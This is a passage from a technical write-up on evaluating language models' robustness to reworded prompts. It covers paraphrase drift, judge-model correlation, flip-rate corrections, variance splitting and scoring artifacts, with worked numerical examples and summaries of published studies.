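| One | 903 | 30 | 3.3% |
| Two, correlation 0 | 856 | 9 | 1.1% |
| Two, correlation 0.39 | 874 | 17 | 2.0% |
| Two, correlation 1 | 903 | 30 | 3.3% |

The 0.39 correlation comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence entailed the other, contradicted it or did neither. Each model disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 28% to 36% of the pairs. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes that k judges are worth as k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between their errors. The nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and the formula gives about 1.4 votes for two judges.

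Majority voting got 72.0% of the verdicts right, and the best single model got 71.8%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so these error rates are probably higher than they would be for clear paraphrases. Disputed pairs may also explain some of the shared errors, since all nine models could reasonably give the minority answer.

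Requiring two acceptances also discards more valid items. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used two judges to check edits meant to change what reviews said about food or service. Measured against human labels, requiring both judges to accept an edit removed 84% of the failed edits and raised the share of correct edits among those kept from 83% to 94%, but it also discarded half of the correct edits. Losing valid items matters less for paraphrases, unless the discarded ones are mostly of one kind.

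Adding a different kind of check often helps more than adding another model. For example, language models tend to label paraphrases as equivalent despite a "minor" change, while a program that compares numbers and their units doesn't have this tendency.

### When one model does several jobs

The problem of shared errors is worst when the same model writes and judges the paraphrases. A model that misread the seed while rewriting it may well misread the pair in the same way. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) had a model judge 6,414 of its own paraphrases of maths problems, and it accepted 95.8%. A judge model from another company accepted 86.1% and rejected 747 paraphrases that the first model had accepted. There are no human verdicts to show which judge was right, so the second may simply have been stricter.

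The effect of a model judging its own writing isn't always as clear. In Kaliutau's experiment, Gemma wrote the reworded passages and approved more of the altered ones than any other judge. But Gemma was also the most lenient judge when only the claim had changed, and rewording raised DeepSeek's error rate more than Gemma's.

Testing that same model adds a bias in its favour. Suppose a model writes the version of the pen problem in which Maya gives pens away before she buys any, because it treats the order as irrelevant. For the same reason, it accepts this version as the judge and answers 19 when tested. Another model reads the prompt more naturally and answers 24, but the tester records a flip only for that second model.

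Regenerating rejected paraphrases until one passes can undo much of a judge's filtering. In *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write seven paraphrases of each question and Llama 3.1 8B check them. If Llama rejected a paraphrase, a model rewrote it until a version passed. In another part of the study, they used an entailment classifier, allowed up to five further attempts, and dropped the question if none passed.

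Suppose the 100 drifted candidates in the earlier example come from 100 seeds that the paraphraser can't reword correctly, perhaps because they contain technical terms. Each attempt has a 30% chance of passing the judge. After five attempts, about 83 of the 100 seeds have a faulty paraphrase that passed, and the faulty share has risen from 3.3% to 8.4%. With unlimited attempts, all 100 seeds eventually have one, and the share returns to 10%, the same as with no judge.

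The damage is smaller if drift is equally likely for every seed and every attempt, because the judge then passes the same mix of faithful and drifted paraphrases each time. In practice, some seeds are harder to paraphrase than others, so a tester should set a low limit on attempts, record how many each paraphrase needed, and send the ones that needed several to a human rater.

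## When paraphrases drift in meaning

Even careful checks miss some faulty paraphrases, and testers then count the resulting flips against the model. A few such flips barely change the measured flip rate of a model that often fails on rewordings, but they can make up most of it for a model that rarely does.

### Four kinds of drift

The seed of the pen problem has the answer 19. Each version below departs from it in a different way.

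| Kind of drift | Wording | Answer as written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed answer | A shop sells pens in packs of 6. Maya buys 4 packs and gives away 6 pens. | 18 |
| Lost condition | A shop sells pens in packs. Maya buys 4 packs and gives away 5 pens. | Unknown |
| New ambiguity | Maya buys 4 packs of pens and gives away 5. Each pack holds 6 pens. | 19 if she gives away pens, impossible if she gives away packs |
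| Changed difficulty | A shop sells pens in packs a quarter the size of a box of 24. Maya buys 4 packs and gives away 5 pens. | 19, with an extra step |

Rewording a single technical term can change the correct answer. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools, includes a rewording of "standard deviation" as "variance measure". Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so if the standard deviation is 3, the variance is 9. A model judge rated 196 of the benchmark's altered texts for equivalence on a five-point scale, and no rated text in the group containing this rewording scored below 3.

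To check whether a rewording has changed a condition, Kaliutau suggests looking for a situation that the original allows and the rewording rules out. "The effect may persist" allows the effect to disappear, but "the effect will persist" does not, so the rewording has added a claim. Looking for a situation that the rewording allows and the original rules out finds lost conditions. For example, the pen seed rules out packs of 10, but the version without a pack size allows them.

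A checker who has just read the seed can easily miss new ambiguity. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) treat "What's the tallest building?" and "What's the highest building?" as equivalent. Most readers would agree, but the second question could also be about altitude, and the answer might then be a hut on a mountain.

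A paraphrase can make a question harder or easier without changing the correct answer, so comparing answers won't reveal the change in difficulty. Lunardi and colleagues reason that their paraphrases keep each question's reasoning requirements, and that changes in performance therefore reflect robustness rather than difficulty. But their instructions to the paraphraser never mentioned difficulty. *SPARTA* (2025) describes paraphrases so long or abstract that they resembled riddles, and model judges often accepted them.

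*RIDE* (2025), a method for rewriting maths problems, has a more useful rule. Its judge must mark down rewrites that reveal intermediate results, give hints or open up a shortcut, but it may accept a problem that is harder than the original. This suits a method designed to produce demanding problems, but in a paraphrase test the harder problems would lower the accuracy of even a model that was perfectly robust to wording.

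### An audit of 400 paraphrases

Researchers usually check only a sample of their paraphrases. An exception is *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le and colleagues, 2026), which looked for signs that a model works through a problem without writing down the steps, partly by measuring how often its answer stayed the same when the question was reworded. Qwen3-4B, a small model, wrote two paraphrases for each of 200 questions, covering GSM8K, yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic and facts. The researchers then compared the numbers in all 400 paraphrases with those in the original questions.

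Thirteen paraphrases, or 3.25%, contained different numbers. Singh and colleagues considered the quantities equivalent in all 13 and concluded that drift was rare. In one, "a decade" had become "10 years". Another changed "triple digits" to "above 99", which isn't quite equivalent, because 1,000 is above 99 but has four digits. Comparing numbers also can't detect drift that leaves the numbers unchanged, such as a paraphrase that wrongly says "gives away 5 packs". The real share of drifted paraphrases could therefore be lower or higher than 3.25%.

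Some of the paraphrases stated an intermediate result that the model was supposed to work out. In one question, someone had five pen pals and stopped writing to two of them, and the paraphrase referred to "the remaining 3". This is the same fault as starting the pen problem with "Maya has 24 pens".

The audit also found two mechanical failures with opposite effects. Six paraphrases of GSM8K questions stopped in the middle of a sentence, which probably caused extra flips. For eight other GSM8K questions, the paraphraser returned exact copies. Because Singh and colleagues had removed randomness from the replies, the tested models always gave a copy the same answer as the original. The copies therefore made the models look more consistent than they were.

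### How drift changes the flip rate

Let d be the share of paraphrases that have drifted, f the flip rate on sound paraphrases and g the flip rate on drifted ones. The sound paraphrases make up a share 1 − d of the total, so:

observed flip rate = (1 − d)f + dg

Suppose that d is 3.3%, the audit's figure, used here only as an illustration, and that the model flips on 2% of sound paraphrases and 60% of drifted ones. The sound paraphrases contribute 0.967 × 2%, or 1.9 percentage points, and the drifted ones contribute 0.033 × 60%, or 2.0 points. The observed flip rate is therefore 3.9%, and about half of it comes from drifted paraphrases. The table keeps d and g the same and varies the model.

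| True flip rate, f | Observed flip rate | Share of flips due to drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 21.3% | 9% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 51% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 80% |

The error in the observed rate is d(g − f), which is between 1.3 and 2.0 points in every row. This is small for a model that flips on a fifth of sound paraphrases, but it makes the most robust model in the table look about five times as fragile as it is. Paraphrases that were good enough for testing older models may therefore be too faulty for testing current ones.

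Under the formula, drift makes a model look better when g is lower than f, for example because most of the drifted paraphrases have made the problem easier. If f is 20%, g is 5% and a tenth of the paraphrases have drifted, the observed rate is 18.5%.

Drift can even reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a careful model flips on 4% of sound paraphrases and a careless one on 6%. When a paraphrase has changed the problem, the careful model usually answers the changed version, so it departs from the answer key on 80% of drifted paraphrases. The careless model usually answers as if the problem were unchanged, so it departs from the key on only 20%. If a tenth of the paraphrases have drifted, the observed flip rates are 11.6% for the careful model and 7.4% for the careless one.

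The value of d depends heavily on which model writes the paraphrases. For *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific analysis, people inspected 50 paraphrases from each of three models. They judged 96% of those by GPT-OSS 20B to be equivalent to the original question, compared with 78% for Qwen3 4B and 62% for Gemma 3 27B. At least 94% of each model's paraphrases were fluent, so fluency is not a reliable sign that a paraphrase kept the original meaning.

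### The University of Maryland study

Faghih and colleagues, at the University of Maryland, tried harder than most to keep drift out of their clusters, and they published enough detail to show how far they succeeded. They built the clusters in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini reworded each question, following either a structural tip, such as reordering the clauses, or a tone, such as polite or confident.
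2. A program discarded near-copies. It divided the number of words that the two texts shared by the length of the shorter one, and kept a paraphrase only if the result was below 0.8.
3. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the two questions had the same intent, assumptions and constraints, and could be answered in the same way.
4. An entailment classifier checked that each question followed from the other, with a threshold of 0.75.

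They then tested the 13 models, with randomness turned off, on up to 1,129 questions from each of four benchmarks: TruthfulQA, GSM8K, SimpleQA (factual knowledge), and MATH-500 (mathematics). They define the mismatch rate as how often a model's result for the seed differs from its most common result across the cluster. The table gives some of these rates.

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
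| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9% | 9.1% | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 16.4% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 15.7% | 17.2% | 13.7% | 12.1% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 21.8% | 23.1% | 11.4% | 11.9% |

Faghih and colleagues also compared the share of questions that a model answered correctly in every wording with the share that it answered correctly in at least one. For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, these were 58.5% and 85.7%, compared with 76.3% for the seed questions alone. They interpret the higher figure as knowledge that the model has but doesn't retrieve reliably. Drift can widen this gap, because a single faulty paraphrase can lower the first figure by causing the only wrong answer in a cluster, and a single paraphrase that hints at the answer can raise the second by producing the only correct one.

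If models do have such hidden knowledge, rewording a question might help them retrieve it. Faghih and colleagues had seven models write their own paraphrases before answering SimpleQA questions, and six gave more correct answers. But the benefit is doubtful in some cases. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer far less often.

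The human check of about 1,250 accepted pairs, described earlier, gives a direct estimate of d. The raters disagreed with the automatic checks on 2.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, 3.1% from SimpleQA, 5.4% from MATH-500 and 7.6% from GSM8K. If the raters were right, about one in 13 of the GSM8K paraphrases had drifted.

That much drift could account for the whole fall in GPT-4.1's average accuracy on GSM8K, from 94.0% on the seeds to 89.7% across the clusters. This would happen if the model did as well on sound paraphrases as on seeds and matched the answer key on about a third of the drifted ones. The fall is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4.1 is sensitive to wording. Llama-3 8B lost 6.4 points, and drift could explain at most about 5.9 of them, even if the model got every drifted paraphrase wrong.

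The mismatch rate should be much less vulnerable, because a single faulty paraphrase can't change the most common result in a cluster of eight. If paraphrases drifted independently at a rate of 7.6%, only about one cluster in 9,000 would have more than half of its paraphrases drift.

### What stricter filtering changed

To check whether loose filtering had caused their results, Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with a second judge alongside GPT-4.1-mini, keeping only the paraphrases that both judges accepted. The table gives the mismatch rates for some of the models.

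| | GPT-4.1-mini only | GPT-5 must also agree | GPT-5.4-mini must also agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66% | 1.35% | 2.18% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 1.98% | 2.67% |
| GPT-4o | 2.88% | 2.08% | 2.69% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.12% | 2.91% | 2.69% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 10.64% | 9.51% | 9.36% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.70% | 12.77% | 11.56% |
| Llama-3 8B | 13.68% | 13.10% | 12.62% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 17.70% | 18.78% | 19.15% |
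| Average paraphrases per question | 8.44 | 7.30 | 4.37 |

Faghih and colleagues conclude that the patterns hold and that loosely checked paraphrases did not create them. This is true in that no model's mismatch rate fell to zero, and the weaker models' rates barely changed. But requiring GPT-5 to agree that the paraphrases were equivalent cut GPT-4.1-mini's apparent instability by about half and GPT-4.1's by more than a third. Llama-3.1 8B's rate fell by 1.1 points, the same as GPT-4.1's, but this was only about a tenth of its total. The formula predicts this pattern if drift adds a similar number of points to every model's rate.

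Such a large effect on a majority measure also suggests that the drift was concentrated in certain clusters. GPT-4.1-mini may have misinterpreted some seeds in the same way each time it reworded them, and then accepted those paraphrases when it was used as the judge.

Drift may not explain the whole decline. The fall from 2.66% to 1.35% is small, about 13 fewer questions out of nearly 1,000. The stricter filter also removed many sound paraphrases. After the second check, people agreed with the verdicts on about 97.7% of GSM8K pairs. If that figure applies to the GPT-5 filter, then GPT-5 removed about 14 of every 100 paraphrases in the original clusters, of which roughly 6 had drifted and 8 were sound. Those 8 may have differed more from the seed in wording, in which case removing them would lower the mismatch rate even though their meaning was the same.

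GPT-5.4-mini was stricter but not more accurate. It removed about 48% of paraphrases, although people would have rejected only about 8%. This may be why it reduced the GPT-4 models' mismatch rates less than GPT-5 did.

The clusters also shrank, which by itself affects the mismatch rate. Suppose a model answers a seed correctly but fails a random 20% of sound paraphrases. It will get most paraphrases wrong in 2.0% of clusters with nine paraphrases, but in 5.8% of clusters with five. Smaller clusters therefore tend to raise the mismatch rate of a fairly accurate model, so the reduction in size probably hid part of the improvement. Randomly removing paraphrases from the original clusters until they were the same size as the filtered ones would have separated the two effects.

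On balance, the refiltering is good evidence that weak models are unstable. It is much weaker evidence for the exact rates for strong models, where drift in meaning may account for a quarter to a half of the original rate.

### A stress test with unmeasured drift

Few studies allow even this much analysis. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) tested Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice science questions from the ARC benchmark. Each model answered questions that the other had reworded, and accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points. Navarro Carranza suggests that high benchmark scores may partly reflect memorised questions.

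Navarro Carranza acknowledges "occasional semantic drift" and reports that manual inspection found paraphrases that added or omitted information, but doesn't say how many. The automatic checks could not have caught these paraphrases, because they tested only whether a paraphrase was non-empty, different from the original and long enough.

A rough calculation shows why the missing drift rate matters. Qwen's accuracy on the easier ARC questions fell from 90% to 84%. If Qwen guessed among four options whenever a paraphrase had drifted, it would score 25% on those questions, and a drift rate of about 9% would explain the entire fall. Mistral's fall from 84% to 74% on the same questions would require a drift rate of about 17%. The inspection for InfiniteScienceGym suggests that such rates are quite possible for small paraphrasers.

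If a paraphrase still failed the checks after repeated attempts, Navarro Carranza used the original question instead, as Chataigner and colleagues did. This biased the result in the opposite direction. Without a count of either problem, we can't tell whether the true effect is larger or smaller than the reported one.

### Auditing the flips

The most efficient remedy is to have people read the paraphrases that caused flips. Cho and colleagues did something similar. They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, altering inputs in 36 ways, including typos, synonyms and paraphrases, and checking whether the outputs changed as expected. They then inspected more than 900 apparent failures by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of a false alarm was a badly altered input, such as a "misspelling" that turned "the capital of Chile" into "the apitpul of Chile".

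Repeating the test doesn't remove these false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran the failed tests ten times in all, and 46% of the failures caused by a faulty input recurred in every run, compared with 21% of the real faults. This makes sense, because a faulty prompt is still faulty every time it is run. A tester who kept only the most repeatable flips would therefore keep a larger share of those caused by drift than of those caused by real faults.

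Auditing only the paraphrases that cause flips can remove nearly all of the error from drift. With the numbers used above (d = 3.3%, f = 2% and g = 60%), the model flips on 39 of 1,000 paraphrases, of which 20 have drifted and 19 are sound. If checkers read those 39 and identify the 20 to remove, the measured flip rate falls from 3.9% to 1.9% (19 of 980), close to the true rate of 2%. The 13 drifted paraphrases that caused no flip are still in the total, but they hardly affect the result.

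As in a search for failing wordings, the tester should mix in an equal number of paraphrases that caused no flip, here 39, without telling the checkers which are which. In this example, only about 1% of the paraphrases without a flip have drifted, so if the checkers reject 15% of them, they are probably being too strict and are likely to be throwing out real failures as well.

An equal sample is too small to estimate d itself. Even if the checkers find no drift in the 39 paraphrases, up to about 7% of all paraphrases without a flip could have drifted.

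### Several levels of strictness

Repeating the analysis with progressively stricter filters, as Faghih and colleagues did, shows how much a result depends on paraphrases that only some checks accept. The comparison is more informative if every level uses the same seeds and the same number of paraphrases per seed. If the flip rate keeps falling as the filter tightens, the tester should not treat the lowest rate as final, because some paraphrases that pass the strictest filter may still have drifted in meaning.

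The levels can include checks on fluency as well as meaning. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses two-way entailment but warns that entailment classifiers often accept ungrammatical text. It therefore also measures how much harder the altered text is for a language model to predict than the original. This check would catch some garbled paraphrases that keep the original meaning.

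A judge can rate difficulty separately. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) rewrote advanced problems, changing their settings and answers, and some of the new versions may have been harder. A judge that had not seen any model's results compared the difficulty of each pair. It rated 537 pairs as equally difficult, 487 rewrites as harder and 27 as easier. On the 537 equal pairs, accuracy still fell by an average of 3.4 points across 18 models, so added difficulty is unlikely to fully explain the drop. These rewrites were not paraphrases, but the same procedure would work for a paraphrase cluster.

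The strictest level could consist of changes that a program can verify almost completely. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) made 677 pairs of GSM8K problems by replacing the characters' names or changing the format of numbers, such as "$5" to "5 dollars", and discarded any pair that had become ambiguous. Drift should be very rare in such a set. But these changes cover only a small part of how people reword things, so a low flip rate on them doesn't prove that the flips on fuller paraphrases come from drift.

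### Deliberate changes of meaning

A tester can check both the filter and the model by adding prompts whose meaning has been deliberately changed. Habibullah and colleagues give useful instructions for writing them. The new problem should resemble the original at a glance and have about the same length and register, but anyone who copies the original reasoning should get the wrong answer. The writer must also state in one sentence what changed and why the answer is different. For the pen problem, Maya could give away "5 pens from each pack", which leaves her with 4 pens instead of 19.

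The share of prompts with altered content that pass the filter shows how much drift it misses. Tran ran such a control on IBM's catalogue of prompt changes. The model judge accepted an average of 15% of the changes that altered the content, compared with 67% of those intended to preserve the meaning. The judge could therefore distinguish the two groups, but it would still let some real changes through.

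If the same prompts are given to the tested model, the share of its answers that differ from the seed's key is an estimate of g. This share also shows whether a low flip rate comes from robustness or from insensitivity to changes in meaning. A model that flips on 2% of sound paraphrases and 90% of deliberate changes is responding closely to what the prompts mean. If it flips on only 10% of the deliberate changes, it may be repeating its usual answer to a familiar problem. This estimate of g may be too high, though, because planted changes can be more obvious than accidental drift.

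Edits that deliberately change a prompt's meaning should alter about as much text as the paraphrases do. *Compared to What?* (2026) makes this point about testing whether a meaningful edit, such as a change to a patient's details, affects a model. It compares the edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar fraction of the text, and likens the paraphrase to a placebo. In a robustness test, the paraphrases are under test and the meaningful edits serve as the control, but the comparison is just as unfair if one kind of prompt differs from the seed by a word and the other by a whole paragraph.

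### Reporting drift with the score

A flip rate is much easier to interpret if the tester also reports d, how many paraphrases people checked, and how they chose them. Rearranging the formula then gives a corrected rate:

f = (observed flip rate − dg) / (1 − d)

Suppose people check 400 randomly chosen paraphrases and find that 13 have drifted. The estimate of d is then 3.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9% to 5.5%. If g is 60% and the observed flip rate is 3.9%, the corrected rate is 2.0%, with a range of 0.6% to 2.8%. If the observed rate is 21.3%, the range is 19.0% to 20.6%. The true ranges are wider, because these leave out the uncertainty in g and in the observed rate. For a very robust model, even 400 checked paraphrases are too few to determine the flip rate precisely, which is another reason to audit the flips directly.

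A small audit that finds no drift can be falsely reassuring. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which studies how models choose between protecting living beings and objects, inspected 50 of 262 filtered paraphrases and found no changes in meaning. If those 50 were a random sample, as many as 13 of the 262 (5%) could still have drifted.

A low d is less impressive if the paraphrases hardly differ from the seeds. Yu and colleagues had several models reword TruthfulQA questions, then measured how often a model judge accepted the results and how varied they were on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-8B had the highest acceptance rate, 98.7%, but a diversity score of only 0.48, because it often produced near-copies. DeepSeek-V3 had an acceptance rate of 96.4% and a diversity score of 0.88, so its clusters would test robustness harder despite slightly more drift. Testers should therefore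 report how much the wording changed alongside the share of paraphrases that changed in meaning.

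## Turning a cluster's answers into a robustness score

Once the model has answered every prompt, the tester has a grid of right and wrong answers. The tester can compute several scores from it, and a model can look robust on one and fragile on another.

Here is an invented grid for four clusters, each with a seed and four paraphrases. A 1 marks a correct answer and a 0 a wrong one.

| Cluster | Seed | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | Share correct |
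| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Books | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Trains | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Tiles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

An ordinary benchmark would use only the seeds and report an accuracy of 50%. The full grid gives these scores:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean accuracy | 11 of 20 answers | 0.55 |
| All-correct share | 1 of 4 clusters | 25% |
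| Any-correct share | 3 of 4 clusters | 75% |
| Pairwise disagreement | Average of 0, 4/10, 6/10 and 0 | 0.25 |
| Total variance | 0.55 × 0.45 | 0.2475 |
| Variance within clusters | Average of 0, 0.16, 0.24 and 0 | 0.10 |
| Variance between clusters | 0.2475 − 0.10 | 0.1475 |

Mean accuracy estimates how often the model succeeds on a random question in a random wording. It does not measure flips, since a model that always solved 11 of 20 questions and always failed the other 9 would also score 0.55.

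Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two different wordings from one cluster get different marks. Five wordings form ten pairs, and in the books cluster four of those pairs include the single wrong answer, so the disagreement is 0.4. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this measure PromptSensiScore in *ProSA*, and generally regard a model as highly robust if it scores below 0.1. This threshold is lenient for a strong model. A model that fails a random 5% of the wordings of every question has a disagreement of 0.095, which counts as highly robust, but it would get all ten wordings of a question right only about 60% of the time.

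All these scores use only correctness, so they miss changes from one wrong answer to another. A model that answers 24 to every version of a question scores the same as one that answers 24, 29, 18, 4 and 30, if the right answer is 19. The simplest remedy is to compute disagreement on the answers themselves as well. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, go further and use the probabilities behind the answers. They take the response y that the model gave to wording j, and compare its probability under wording j with its probability under another wording i:

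(1 / length of y) × |log( P(y | i) / P(y | j) )|

Their index averages this over all pairs of wordings. If the probability of "19" is 0.9 for the seed and 0.6 for a paraphrase, the model's answer may never change at temperature zero, but the formula gives 0.41 if the answer is a single token. However, many commercial providers don't release these probabilities.

### Larger clusters lower the all-correct share

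If a model has a 95% chance of answering each wording correctly, independently of the others, it gets every wording right in 77% of clusters with five wordings but only 60% of clusters with ten. The any-correct share rises with cluster size instead. If the chance of a correct answer is only 5%, that share is 23% with five wordings and 40% with ten. In practice, failures bunch together in certain clusters, so both changes are smaller, but shares from studies with different cluster sizes still can't be compared directly.

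*Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, from October 2026, solves this by fixing the number of wordings, k. If a cluster has m wordings and the model got c of them right, the chance that k randomly chosen wordings are all right is:

C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from c. For k = 2, the four clusters in the grid give 1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, an average of 0.425. The matching chance that at least one of two wordings is right averages 0.675. (The difference between them, 0.25, is the pairwise disagreement again.) These figures stay comparable if another tester uses eight wordings per cluster.

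The right score depends on how the model will be used. If a program can check each answer and the user can rephrase and try again, the model only needs to get one wording right. If nobody checks the answers, it needs to be right however the user phrases the question. The October 2026 study compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini with the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B on BFCL, a benchmark in which models call software functions. Their mean accuracies were nearly equal, but GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 percentage points ahead on getting all five wordings right and 6.8 points behind on getting at least one of the five right.

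Among 118 pairs of models whose mean accuracies were within 2 points of each other, the two scores ranked 62 in opposite orders. Only 11 of these reversals had gaps of more than 2 points on both scores, and 8 of those were statistically significant.

### Splitting the variance

If a model gets a share p of a cluster's wordings right, the variance within that cluster is p(1 − p). This is zero when the model is always right or always wrong, and largest when it is right half the time. It averages 0.10 across the grid. The remaining 0.1475 of the total variance comes from some questions being harder than others.

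Romanou and colleagues define a model's brittleness as the within-question share of the total, which is 0.10/0.2475, or 40%, for this grid. A ratio like this can mislead, because it also rises when the questions are all about equally hard for the model. Compare two invented models:

- One model fails a random 2% of the wordings of every question. Its within-cluster variance is 0.0196, and since no question is harder than any other, so is its total variance. Its brittleness is 100%.
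- The other model always solves 40% of the questions, never solves another 40%, and gets half the wordings right on the remaining 20%. Its within-cluster variance is 0.05 and its total is 0.25, so its brittleness is 20%.

The model with the higher brittleness has a pairwise disagreement of only about 4%, compared with 10% for the other model. Testers should therefore report the within-cluster variance as well as the ratio.

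The split also assumes that the wordings test the same thing. For this to hold, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires the task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method to stay the same. If a paraphrase changes the meaning, any answer flips that result also add to the within-cluster variance.

### Subtracting the noise floor

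Some of the within-cluster variance would appear even if the tester submitted the same wording every time. With repeat runs, the total splits into three parts:

total variance = question difficulty + effect of wording + variation between runs

To separate the last two, the tester compares two rates of disagreement. Let S be the chance that two runs of the same wording get different marks, and D the same chance for one run each of two different wordings. The variance due to wording is (D − S)/2.

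*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* measured both rates for four models from 2024 and 2025, using seven wordings per question and five runs of each wording at a temperature of 0.7. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B had an S of 6.6% and a D of 17.2%. The variance due to wording was therefore 0.053, and repetition alone would have produced 38% of the disagreements. D was significantly higher than S in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, which answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, so its answers could rarely change between correct and incorrect.

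Setting the temperature to zero reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it. In the same study, four model setups answered 6,596 wordings of GSM8K questions twice at temperature zero, and 1.2% to 2.3% of the marks changed between runs. The share correct changed in 5.5% to 11.6% of clusters, a higher rate because each cluster contains several wordings and a changed mark on any of them can change its share.

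Temperature zero can also exaggerate the effect of wording. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 19, a probability of 0.52 on the seed and 0.48 on a paraphrase, and otherwise answers 24. At temperature zero, it always answers 19 to the seed and 24 to the paraphrase, which looks like a complete reversal. At a temperature of 1, it is right 52% of the time on the seed and 48% on the paraphrase. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this can turn random variation into fixed differences between questions that repeated runs cannot average out. It is better to test at the temperature users will get and to run each wording several times.

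A comparison with the noise floor has to use the same scale on both sides. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 150 BFCL tasks ten times at temperature zero and also tested four prompt changes that didn't reword the request itself, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general instruction to use the tools. They report that the standard deviation from changing the prompt was 11 to 58 times larger than from rerunning it. But their rerun figure is the standard deviation of the average over 150 tasks, while their prompt figure is the standard deviation of differences on single tasks. An average over 150 independent tasks has a standard deviation about 12 times smaller than a single task's, so most of the reported gap could come from this mismatch.

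The published correlations and standard deviations imply the following rates of disagreement on single tasks:

| Model | Same prompt, two runs | Two versions of the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.3% | 3.5% |

On this scale, changing the prompt clearly mattered for two of the models, but for Llama 3.3 70B it made no more difference than rerunning the same prompt.

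### Flips that come from the marking

Rigid marking also creates flips, for example when a program accepts "19" but not "nineteen". Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid marking caused much of the sensitivity in earlier studies. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on six benchmarks, with 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format around each question.

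The older method of scoring multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a model judge graded the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

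This is strong evidence that rigid scoring can create large swings in accuracy, but a model judge may not be the only way to prevent them. On MATH, a program that simplified algebraic expressions before comparing them was about as stable as the judge. The ARC comparison also changed both how answers were obtained and how they were scored, because the judge read the model's written replies, while the older method didn't have the model write any.

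Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 300 questions, 50 from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions had the same result every time, with 86% for ARC-Challenge and 52% for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. These results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that templates have minimal impact on whether answers are correct.

The two findings are compatible. The standard deviation of 0.005 describes average accuracy, which can hide flips that offset one another. "The same result under all 12 templates" is also a demanding standard, much like the all-correct share. If each template independently gave an unusual result on just 2.6% of questions, only 73% of questions would have 12 matching results. Random variation between runs could also account for some of the changes. Better marking therefore appears to remove most of the swing in the averages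 but leave a moderate number of flips on individual questions.

Model judges add some noise of their own. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 44.7% of the variance in a judge's scores came from differences within the same question rather than between questions. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (July 2026) found much less noise with a fixed panel of three judges, where differences between a model's repeated answers contributed 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as the judging did. Deciding whether an answer matches a key of 19 should be easier than scoring quality. A tester can measure the judge's noise by having it mark the same stored answers several times.

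### Brittlebench's results for paraphrases

Brittlebench, Meta's framework, has most of these problems. Romanou and colleagues published it in March 2026 and revised it that October. They count a change as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to reach it. The 99.8% preservation rate they report comes from the GPT-5 check described earlier, which covered typos and similar damage but not the paraphrases.

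Three experts rated the quality of those paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The researchers sensibly included some deliberately poor paraphrases to make sure the raters used the whole scale. But a paraphrase can get a 4 for quality and still change the answer, so the ratings don't directly test whether the paraphrases meet the researchers' own definition.

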